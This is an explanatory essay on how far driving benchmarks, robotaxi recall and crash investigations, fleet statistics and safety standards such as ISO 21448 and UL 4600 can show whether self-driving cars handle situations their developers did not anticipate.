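Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, show how much this can matter. Their software surrounds an existing driving model with hand-designed skills, such as passing an obstacle or waiting for a gap in traffic. AI coding agents study records of earlier drives and revise the skills, while the driving model itself stays fixed. Huang and colleagues first developed the software on other CARLA tests, measured it on Fail2Drive, and then revised it on Fail2Drive. These are success rates over familiar and altered routes together:

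| Version | With AutoMoT (%) | With SimLingo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 64.0 | 67.2 |
| With the software, before revision on Fail2Drive | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| With the software, after revision on Fail2Drive | 89.0 | 92.0 |

Developing the system on other tests raised success by 18 points with AutoMoT and by nearly 13 with SimLingo. Revising it on Fail2Drive added another 7 and 12 points, respectively. The results from before that revision are better evidence of how the system handles scenes its developers had not worked on, although Fail2Drive had been public since April 2026 and the developers could have read about its hay bales and walls.

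The revisions also helped beyond the scenes that prompted them. On Longest6, a set of 36 longer routes that Huang and colleagues did not use during development, the driving score rose from 44 to 52 with AutoMoT and from 39 to 47 with SimLingo. A better way to pass an obstacle helps on many roads. But after the revisions, Fail2Drive could no longer test how the system handles situations its developers did not anticipate.

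*AutoAgent0* raises a milder version of the same concern. Its developers added detectors for pedestrians and stationary obstacles, which had troubled earlier models on Fail2Drive, but did not measure how much the detectors contributed. They left the detectors out on NavSafe-∞, a photorealistic test with 280 safety-critical scenes, and SparseDriveV2's success rate there still rose from 48.8% to 63.6%. Better detectors therefore can't explain all of the system's gains.

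### What a good score would predict

A high score on Waymo's recordings suggests that a system usually picks an acceptable path for the next few seconds in the kinds of rare scenes that Waymo knows how to find. The score can't be used to estimate how often a car would fail per mile, because Waymo chose scenes for being rare and difficult, not in proportion to how often they occur. It also doesn't show whether the car could recover from its own mistakes.

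A high score on altered CARLA routes shows that a model does not depend on the particular cues the researchers changed. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on real roads but not sufficient. It may not even be necessary, since a car trained on real camera images could drive well on real roads but fail in CARLA because the graphics look wrong. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes more realistic simulators as a natural next step but says they currently require too many resources for tests that need many repeated drives.

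The prediction also depends on how the test treats a car that stops. AutoAgent0's developers tried stricter and looser settings of its path checker on 34 Fail2Drive routes. At the setting they chose, the car succeeded on 30 routes, collided twice, and ran out of time on two routes. At the strictest setting, it had no collisions but ran out of time on 12 routes and succeeded on only 22.

Failures on these tests are easier to interpret than successes. If a simulated car avoids roadworks marked with cones but drives into the same roadworks without them, engineers have found a specific weakness to look for in a real car. If it avoids both, they have ruled out that weakness but learned little about how the car would handle other unusual obstacles. An outside examiner could get stronger evidence by using Fail2Drive's published tools to build new scenes after developers had finished the system,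 and keeping those scenes private until the test.

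## What investigations of robotaxi failures show

Driverless cars meet new situations on public roads, so no examiner has to create them or keep them secret. When a car handles one badly, investigators sometimes publish enough detail to reconstruct what went wrong. It helps to compare these cases by whether the developers had foreseen this kind of situation, what the system perceived, what it did, and whether the failure recurred once the developers knew about it.

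Most of the evidence comes from two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. In a robotaxi recall, the company usually changes the software remotely or restricts where the cars may drive, and rarely takes them off the road. The company also writes the recall report that NHTSA publishes, so many of the fault descriptions below are Waymo's own.

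### Three older cases

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An operator sat at the wheel but was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software's label for her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

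People cross roads away from crossings every day, so Uber's engineers must have known about it, but they left it out of the design. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. The NTSB put the main blame on the operator and named Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing cause. Uber stopped testing on public roads and changed the software before resuming that December.

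In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as Cruise had designed it to do after one, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled the software in November. Cruise had anticipated collisions, and its plan to clear the lane was sensible after a minor one but dangerous with a person under the car.

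Two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023 come closer to a situation nobody had anticipated. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo described a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight in a shared turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane, where a robotaxi was approaching from behind. The robotaxi hit the pickup because its software wrongly predicted the pickup's motion, presumably because vehicles normally travel in the direction they point.

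The tow truck kept going after the first collision, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January, and its February filing described no further collisions of this kind. Waymo's engineers must have known about tow trucks, but they had probably not considered this arrangement of truck, pickup and lanes. The second collision also illustrates a weakness of fleets, because both cars made the same mistake by running the same software, while two human drivers might have reacted differently to the pickup.

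### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). According to NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it.

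Waymo explained a related fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had slowed or stopped for school buses as they should, but the software also had features to keep a car from holding up *priority vehicles*, which include public buses and school buses. If the software calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, the car would drive on to get out of the way. These features had not caused this problem before a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do.

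The scene was familiar. Waymo's engineers had designed the software to stop for school buses and to avoid obstructing them, but a change elsewhere in the software brought these two goals into conflict. A test with stopped buses before August could have gone perfectly without revealing what would happen in September.

Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, the cars no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

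*Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reported the company's view that its updates had meaningfully improved performance. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes, at least five of them after Waymo's update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Those five are weak evidence against the fix if some cars had not yet received it. Later events are harder to explain that way. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 to find out whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

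A later case involved human error. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the morning of 12 January 2026. It sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the worker answered "No" and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

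The November fix could have worked as Waymo intended without preventing this incident. The car had stopped and sent the worker a question about the right fact, but the worker answered incorrectly. Engineers can remove one cause of a failure and leave another that produces the same result.

### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car had detected possibly impassable floodwater and had "proceeded at reduced speed". The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* links the recall that followed to severe weather in San Antonio, Texas.

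The system had recognised the danger but responded wrongly, so better recognition of unfamiliar objects, which the anomaly-segmentation tests measure, would not have helped. Waymo did not explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it on faster roads. One possible reason is that a car that stops in a fast lane could be hit from behind. Slowing down is also sensible for a puddle, and a car may have trouble telling from the surface how deep the water is.

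Waymo had evidently thought about floods before the incident. Earlier in 2026 it had shown that it could simulate a flooded cul-de-sac, and on the day of the incident it imposed restrictions it called "additional", which suggests that it already had some. The new restrictions applied to all 3,791 driverless cars and used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

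This interim remedy narrowed the cars' operational design domain but did not improve how they respond to deep water. In its filing, dated 6 May, Waymo said it was still developing a final remedy. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets. The restrictions had apparently not kept the cars out of the water. Such restrictions can work only if someone predicts where the water will be, so the cars also need a safe response to flooding that no one predicted.

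### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks are one of the most foreseeable hazards on a road. They were also one of the 11 categories that Waymo used in 2025 to search its own logs for rare scenes. Yet its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026:

| When | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures |
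| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software in June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Waymo recorded 11 more closed-lane incidents | California banned its driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo issued another recall |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described the spring events and gave two causes for the May entries into work zones. The software either failed to recognise the work zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard. Waymo did not say what share of the entries each cause explained. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, since avoiding other hazards is normally good driving.

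CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS San Francisco about a ride in May when he saw signs, flashing lights and police in the distance as the car "sped up". His account shows how obvious the work zone was to a person inside the car, but it can't establish which of the two causes was responsible.

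The June update addressed both. It made the software better at recognising work zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when the software detected that it might be in one. Slowing down this way can't help if the software hasn't recognised the zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote workers do more to help. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

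The next incidents came about three months later. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, based on the new recall documents, that eight occurred between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury. In the incident that California cited, three robotaxis entered an active work zone near Burlingame on 5 November.

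California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered work zones. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued tests with human specialists behind the wheel. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can safely handle work zones and emergency vehicles, according to *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

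Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November and attributed the events to "unusual circumstances". The recall covers 4,488 cars. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month and is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

The June update did not solve the problem, and by then Waymo's engineers had records of 13 earlier entries to study. The update may still have helped, despite these counts. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo expanded its California service area in August. More driving could produce more incidents even if each mile had become safer.

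### Police instructions

A day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, patrol cars in a rolling roadblock, or traffic break, turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. This holds traffic back while someone clears debris or an accident ahead.

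Hogan recalls that the first traffic break he met confused him. He still slowed down and stayed behind the police, because an officer weaving about with lights on probably didn't want to be overtaken. The situation was new to him, but he could apply general knowledge about what police do and why. The robotaxi did not respond that way, though it is unclear from the public accounts whether its software recognised the patrol cars as police.

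A traffic break is a standard manoeuvre in California, so Waymo could have prepared for one. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but according to Waymo, this applied when the software detected that the car might be in a work zone. A traffic break on an open stretch of freeway might not meet that condition. If so, the engineers had prepared for both police and closed lanes, but had made the response to police depend too much on detecting a work zone.

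The other recall of 19 November concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped for an officer at an intersection. Passing vehicles then briefly hid the officer. The way ahead seemed open, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces what is almost certainly Waymo's first report of the same crash, with the day blacked out. It places the crash in Austin and gives a speed of 8 mph. An officer had directed the other driver into the intersection. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles needed towing. Waymo recorded that the crash was within the operational design domain, so it had not excluded intersections like this one from its service.

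A person who has seen an officer signal "stop" will usually keep waiting when a lorry passes between them. For a car to do the same, its software has to store the instruction and keep applying it while no officer is visible. A camera image from that moment would show an ordinary clear junction, so a detector for unusual images would probably not flag it, even though the officer had signalled "stop" a few seconds earlier.

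A car that stores an officer's instruction to wait could block the junction if the officer leaves without signalling it to go. Engineers therefore have to decide how long an instruction lasts and what else can end it. Waymo began sending out its update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, so there has been little time to learn how well its solution works.

### Fallbacks and their assumptions

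A car doesn't need to interpret every strange scene correctly if it can reliably stop or get help, the way Google's car stopped for the duck. But developers also make assumptions about when a fallback will work, and those assumptions can be wrong even in situations the developers know well.

On 20 December 2025, a power outage across a large part of San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark light as an all-way stop, and Waymo had programmed its cars to do so. The company later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and it said it would revise them.

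Remote workers who normally keep up with requests can quickly fall behind in an outage. Suppose 500 cars each need one remote answer an hour, and ten workers take a minute per answer. The workers can give 600 answers an hour, so few cars wait long. In an outage, each car might need an answer after every ten minutes of driving. The workers can still give only 600 answers an hour, so each car gets one about every 50 minutes. A typical car would drive for ten minutes and stand still for about 40.

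The service in this example depends on cars needing help at different times. That is a reasonable assumption for obstacles such as ducks and fallen branches, but an outage affects every car in the area at once. Stopping is also a bigger problem when many cars do it together. A single stationary robotaxi is a nuisance, but dozens at dark junctions can block traffic across a neighbourhood, including fire engines.

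In the Austin school-bus case, the procedure relied on one remote worker to see the scene correctly, and that worker's wrong answer sent the car past the bus. Workload was apparently not the problem. A second worker might have caught the mistake, but having someone check every answer would roughly double the workload and make a backlog more likely in the next outage.

Cruise designed its cars to pull over after a crash on the assumption that they could move safely. Waymo had a person direct this move after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. This was slower than an automatic manoeuvre, but it gave someone a chance to find out where the child was before the car moved.

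Sometimes neither the car nor a remote worker can resolve the situation. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site that cites TechCrunch, describes a grass fire beside Interstate 280 in August 2025. The highway patrol was sending traffic back the way it had come, which a Waymo car could not do. If that account is right, a remote worker called 911, and an officer from the same force that was dealing with the emergency spent about 30 minutes moving the car.

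### Scenes, combinations and responses

Learner drivers hear about almost all of these kinds of situations before taking a test. Another Waymo recall, in 2025, followed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*. FOX 26 Houston's *Waymo recalls over 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* quotes the agency's concern about "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

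As with the duck, whether developers had foreseen these events depends on how specifically one describes them. It is more useful to ask what the engineers would have needed to know to prevent the failure.

For the pickup and the hidden officer, the engineers needed to think of a combination of circumstances. A simulator could have put an officer, crossing traffic and a blocked view together within a few thousand random scenes if someone had made each one a factor. For the flood, the software had already detected what mattered, so the engineers needed to choose a better response. The school bus scene was familiar to everyone at Waymo, but the car's behaviour surprised them because they had not foreseen how a new prediction method would interact with an old feature.

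Many of the surprises in these cases came from what a system did in a situation its developers already knew about. Developer-relative novelty, as defined earlier, does not include these surprises because it covers only situations. Adding rarer scenes to the training data would not necessarily help, but testing every new release on old and ordinary scenes might, because a change meant to improve one skill can damage another.

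After a first failure, developers know about the kind of situation involved. Waymo's engineers knew about the failures around stopped buses by October 2025 and in closed freeway lanes by April 2026, and both continued after fixes. The engineers may still not have known about particular causes. The cars in Phoenix missed signs at a ramp, while those in the Bay Area drove between cones, and a fix for one might not help with the other. But many failures with different causes in the same well-known kind of situation suggest that the system lacks a reliable general rule for it, such as "stay out of lanes that someone has closed".

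Recurrence can also reflect a difficult trade-off. If engineers make a car too reluctant to pass cones, it may stop in a live freeway lane whenever a cone has fallen off a lorry. The DMV's decision did not depend on which explanation was right. In its statement, the DMV noted that the November incidents followed corrective actions for similar ones in May, and it made Waymo responsible for showing that the next correction works.

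### Hindsight and missing successes

After an accident, the missing precaution tends to look obvious. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. If engineers list 2,000 odd combinations of events, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in the next year, about two will occur. An investigator who later finds those two on the list may ask why nobody dealt with them, but at the start of the year the engineers had no way to tell them from the rest.

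One safeguard against hindsight bias is to judge foresight from evidence that predates the event, such as Waymo's search category for roadworks. The argument that a failure only looks foreseeable in hindsight is also weaker when the failure has happened before. Once cars had driven into closed lanes in Phoenix, the engineers knew which item on their list needed attention.

Investigators also see far more failures than successes. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and Waymo reported the one in Austin because a vehicle needed towing. Companies don't have to report when a car handles something bizarre well. The public knows about the duck because Google's engineers told the story, and about the 7,000 dark signals because Waymo was explaining what had gone wrong elsewhere in the city. Recalls can show that a failure exists and sometimes how it happens, but not what share of unfamiliar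 situations the cars handle.

Some failures are much easier to discover than others. The Austin bus in the NTSB's account had cameras that film passing vehicles, and a district without such cameras would probably have found fewer violations. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* notes that an Atlanta television station had aired video of a car driving around a bus the month before NHTSA opened its investigation. The traffic break on Interstate 280 became widely known through a video on social media.

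NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. The violation rate depends on that number, since the 19 violations in Austin would be 10% of 190 encounters but only 0.1% of 19,000. The agency also asked for each car's planned path, its predictions of other road users' movements, and an explanation of its decisions. These records would show what the system perceived much better than a short crash report can. For instance, Waymo's first report on the Austin intersection crash did not mention that the car had lost sight of the officer.

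Nearly all the recent cases involve Waymo, which the Los Angeles Times describes as the "virtually undisputed leader" in robotaxis. A company with more driverless cars on the road can have more failures to report even if its cars are safer, so these cases don't show that Waymo's system is the worst, and they can't replace fleet-wide crash rates.

The table gives the answers to the four questions for the main cases. "Apparently" marks an inference from how the system behaved.

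| Case | Had developers foreseen this kind of situation? | What did the system perceive? | What did it do? | Did the failure recur once they knew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uber, Tempe, 2018** | A commonplace kind, but the design made no provision for it | An object whose label kept changing | Failed to brake in time | Uber stopped testing and changed the software |
| **Cruise, San Francisco, 2023** | Collisions, yes; a person under the car, apparently not | A side impact | Pulled over and dragged the pedestrian | Cruise lost its permits within weeks |
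| **Towed pickup, 2023** | Towing, yes; this arrangement, apparently not | The pickup, with a wrong prediction of its motion | Hit it, then a second car did the same | Waymo's February 2024 filing described no more cases |
| **School buses, 2025–26** | Yes | The bus; in one later case, the software requested help with its signals | Slowed or stopped, then drove on | Yes, after the update |
| **San Francisco outage, December 2025** | Dead lights, yes; so many requests at once, apparently not | Dark traffic signals | Crossed many, but some cars waited for remote confirmation | Unknown |
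| **Flooded road, April 2026** | Yes | Water that might be impassable | Slowed down and drove on | Yes, cars were entering flooded streets in May |
| **Hidden officer, May 2026** | Officers, yes; losing sight of one, apparently not | The officer's signal, then a junction that looked clear | Stopped, then rolled forward | Too early to tell |
| **Closed freeway lanes, 2026** | Yes | In some cases no work zone; in others, a hazard that it ranked higher | Drove into the closed lanes | Yes, after fixes in spring and June |
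| **Rolling roadblock, November 2026** | A standard police manoeuvre; Waymo's preparation is unknown | Unknown | Tried to pass on the shoulder | Freeway rides stopped five days later |

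## Estimating what a fleet has not yet met

Recalls and accident reports describe failures that have already happened. A fleet operator also needs to know how often its cars will meet something none of them has met before. A list of past failures doesn't give that rate directly, but statistical methods can set limits on it, under assumptions that driverless fleets often violate.

### A long run without a failure

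If a certain event, such as a death, has probability p in every mile a fleet drives, and the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is almost exactly e^(−pn).

The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is about 3.0, so

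upper bound ≈ 3 / n.

Under the *rule of three*, a million miles without an event gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about three events per million miles. The true rate could be far lower, but the record is too short to show it.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, used this reasoning to ask how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety before release. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 / 0.0000000109 is about 275 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take more than 12 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence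 about deaths and injuries.

A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 95% upper bound after one event is about 4.74 / n.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, very close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but that doesn't mean it has nearly passed their test. The test requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. Its cars also drive mainly on city streets, while the 1.09 death rate covers every kind of American road.

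The miles also come from many versions of the software. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet was driving nearly four million miles a week by the summer. If Waymo replaced the software every four weeks (an invented schedule), each version would drive about 16 million miles. With no deaths, the upper bound for one version would be 3 / 16 million, or about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate. When most of the software is unchanged, miles from earlier versions are surely some evidence about the current version, but the rule of three can't determine how much.

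### The chance that the next event is new

The rule of three works for an event that somebody has named. For events that nobody has named, engineers can use an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed out of their wartime codebreaking. It needs only a log of events sorted into kinds:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events seen.

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 400 kinds appear in the log only once. The *Good-Turing estimate* is 400 / 10,000, or 4%.

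This works because the next event is in nearly the same position as one removed at random from the log. Of the 10,000 logged events, 400 are the only one of their kind, so a randomly removed event has a 4% chance of having no match among the other 9,999. The next event follows 10,000 events instead of 9,999, so its chance of being new is also about 4%.

The calculation doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or what the missing ones are like. With a log this size, chance error is small. If 100 kinds had appeared exactly twice, for example, the standard error would be about a quarter of a percentage point.

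If a fleet logs one unusual event every 10,000 miles and drives four million miles a week, it will log about 400 events a week. If 4% of those are of new kinds, that is about 16 a week. The developers may have foreseen and prepared for some of these, so 16 is closer to an upper limit on the number they did not anticipate than an estimate of it. Most could also be harmless. A company could repeat the calculation using only events that its cars handled badly, but it would probably have too few for a precise answer.

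### How the assumptions fail

Both calculations assume that future driving will resemble past driving. Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon begin driverless operations in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. It was also adapting its software to a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, and has plans for London, Munich and Singapore. Unlike the cities in Waymo's crash statistics, Denver gets appreciable snow.

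Suppose a fleet expands to Denver, and 20% of the unusual events there are of local kinds missing from the old log, such as encounters with snowploughs. The other 80% resemble events in the old cities, where 4% are new. The chance that an unusual event in Denver is new is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.04, or about 23%. An estimate from the old log would still be 4%, because the log contains no information about how different Denver is.

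A software change can make the old record misleading even if the streets stay the same. After Waymo's August 2025 release, cars that had been stopping for school buses began to drive past them. A log sorted by scene would have listed these events under "stopped school bus", a kind it already contained many times. Good-Turing estimates the chance of a new kind of event, so it can't predict that the car will respond differently to an old one.

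The estimate is also weak because it assumes that events are independent. During the San Francisco power outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in a day. If a company added 7,000 such events to the log of 10,000, all of a kind already in it, the estimate would fall from 4% to 400 / 17,000, or 2.4%. The fleet would seem much less likely to meet something new, although it had only experienced one outage. Counting the outage as one event would avoid this, but someone has to recognise that the 7,000 events had a common cause.

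Cars that share software can also fail for the same reason, as in the two collisions with the towed pickup. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that even if 98% of the cars in a fleet of 1,000 handle an emergency correctly, many will still have trouble. That would leave 20 cars stuck in the same city at the same time, when emergency crews most need the roads.

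The developers' categories may matter most of all. The same 10,000 events could give very different estimates:

| How engineers sort the events | Kinds seen once | Good-Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly ("animal in the road") | 10 | 0.1% |
| More finely ("duck in the road") | 400 | 4% |
| Very finely ("duck in the road, chased by a person in a wheelchair") | 3,000 | 30% |

The numbers are invented, but any log will show the same pattern, because finer categories leave more events as the only one of their kind. No row is the correct one. A useful category groups events that the car can handle in the same way, so to choose categories well, the engineers need to know how the car generalises, which is part of what they want to find out.

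The estimate also depends on which events the cars log. If a car saves an event only when it brakes hard or its software reports low confidence, the log will omit anything strange that the car misclassified as ordinary. The estimate therefore leaves out these mistakes, which could be among the most dangerous events.

### When fixing surprises one by one stalls

Developers can fix the software after each surprise. Whether this eventually makes the cars safe depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. Koopman (2018), in slides for a NASA workshop, compared two imaginary worlds in which a car has an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The light-tailed world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, while the heavy-tailed world has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles.

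The developers test for a billion miles and fix every surprise they see. In this table, the numbers of kinds, the intervals and the final results are Koopman's, and the rows about kinds seen once follow from them:

| | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises at the start | 1 million | 1 million |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
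| Share of kinds seen | Practically all, about 10 times each | 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Practically none | About 990 |
| Good-Turing estimate | Near 0% | About 99% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

In the heavy-tailed world, the developers fix about 1,000 problems, but the car gets only 1% better. They could easily mistake this for progress, since they have fixed everything they found and almost none of the old surprises recur. The Good-Turing estimate would reveal the mistake, because nearly every surprise in the log is the only one of its kind.

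Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" when he applied the idea to the real world, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether unusual events follow such a distribution. A company's log of these events would help, but Waymo's public downloads list crashes and miles, not the unusual events that ended safely.

The heavy-tailed result also depends on each fix removing only one kind of surprise. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 groups of 100, and a more general fix handles a whole group. Each group then appears about once in a billion miles, so the test reveals about 63% of the groups. Fixing those raises the distance between surprises from one million miles to about 2.7 million, compared with 1.01 million when the same amount of driving leads only to single-kind fixes. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman says that generalising from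 road data to classes of unusual situations will help. He objects to a simplistic cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

The argument therefore depends on how broad the fixes are. Waymo's repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes suggests that fixes can be narrower than their developers hope, but one company's experience with one kind of scene isn't enough to show that fixes are generally narrow.

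People could also help a fleet handle rare situations. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero", but says companies need to get serious about how effective it is. A remote worker can recognise a scene that no engineer prepared for, but in the San Francisco outage and the Austin school-bus case, remote workers answered late or incorrectly.

### Standards for what nobody has listed

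ISO 21448 is an international standard about a hazard that ordinary engineering checks can miss, in which every part of a car works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. Engineers call its subject *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. These examples use cases from Waymo and its predecessor at Google:

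| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A woman chasing a duck, once engineers have heard about it and know that the car stops | A flooded fast road, for a car that engineers know will slow down and drive on |
| **Unknown** | A strange scene that nobody has imagined but that the car would handle | The pickup towed backwards at an angle, before December 2023 |

The aim is to make the set of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible. "Unknown" means unknown to the developers, so the unnoticed headlight habit would count even though the system had learned it.

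*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the steps. Engineers specify the system and the conditions it is meant for, and set criteria for acceptable risk. They look for weaknesses in the design and for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. If the resulting risk is too high, they change the system and repeat these steps. Otherwise, they test the system in known hazardous scenarios and then search for unknown ones. Before release, they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

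That last judgement is the hardest, because it concerns scenarios that nobody has found. The standard's test is whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small". It includes 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but not the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the distribution of hazardous scenarios has a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost more than any developer can afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good. Koopman and Widen (2024) object more broadly in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry standards emphasise specifically identified hazards, while a car without a human driver operates in an open world.

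The four classes also don't fit the school-bus failure well, because a known scenario contained an unknown hazard. A team that searched only for unfamiliar scenes would have missed the hazard.

Both problems are reasons to keep looking for unanticipated situations after release. A 2019 revision of the ISO document added a section on monitoring cars in the field. ANSI/UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles, gives monitoring a larger role. The standard grew out of safety work at Carnegie Mellon, according to *ICSE keynote* (2022), the abstract of a talk on why "brute force road testing" can't ensure safety.

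UL 4600 requires a *safety case*, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Developers must also define measurements that would reveal a false claim or assumption in the argument, collect them from cars in service, and act on what they find. These measurements cover surprises, meaning hazards or events that the safety case left out.

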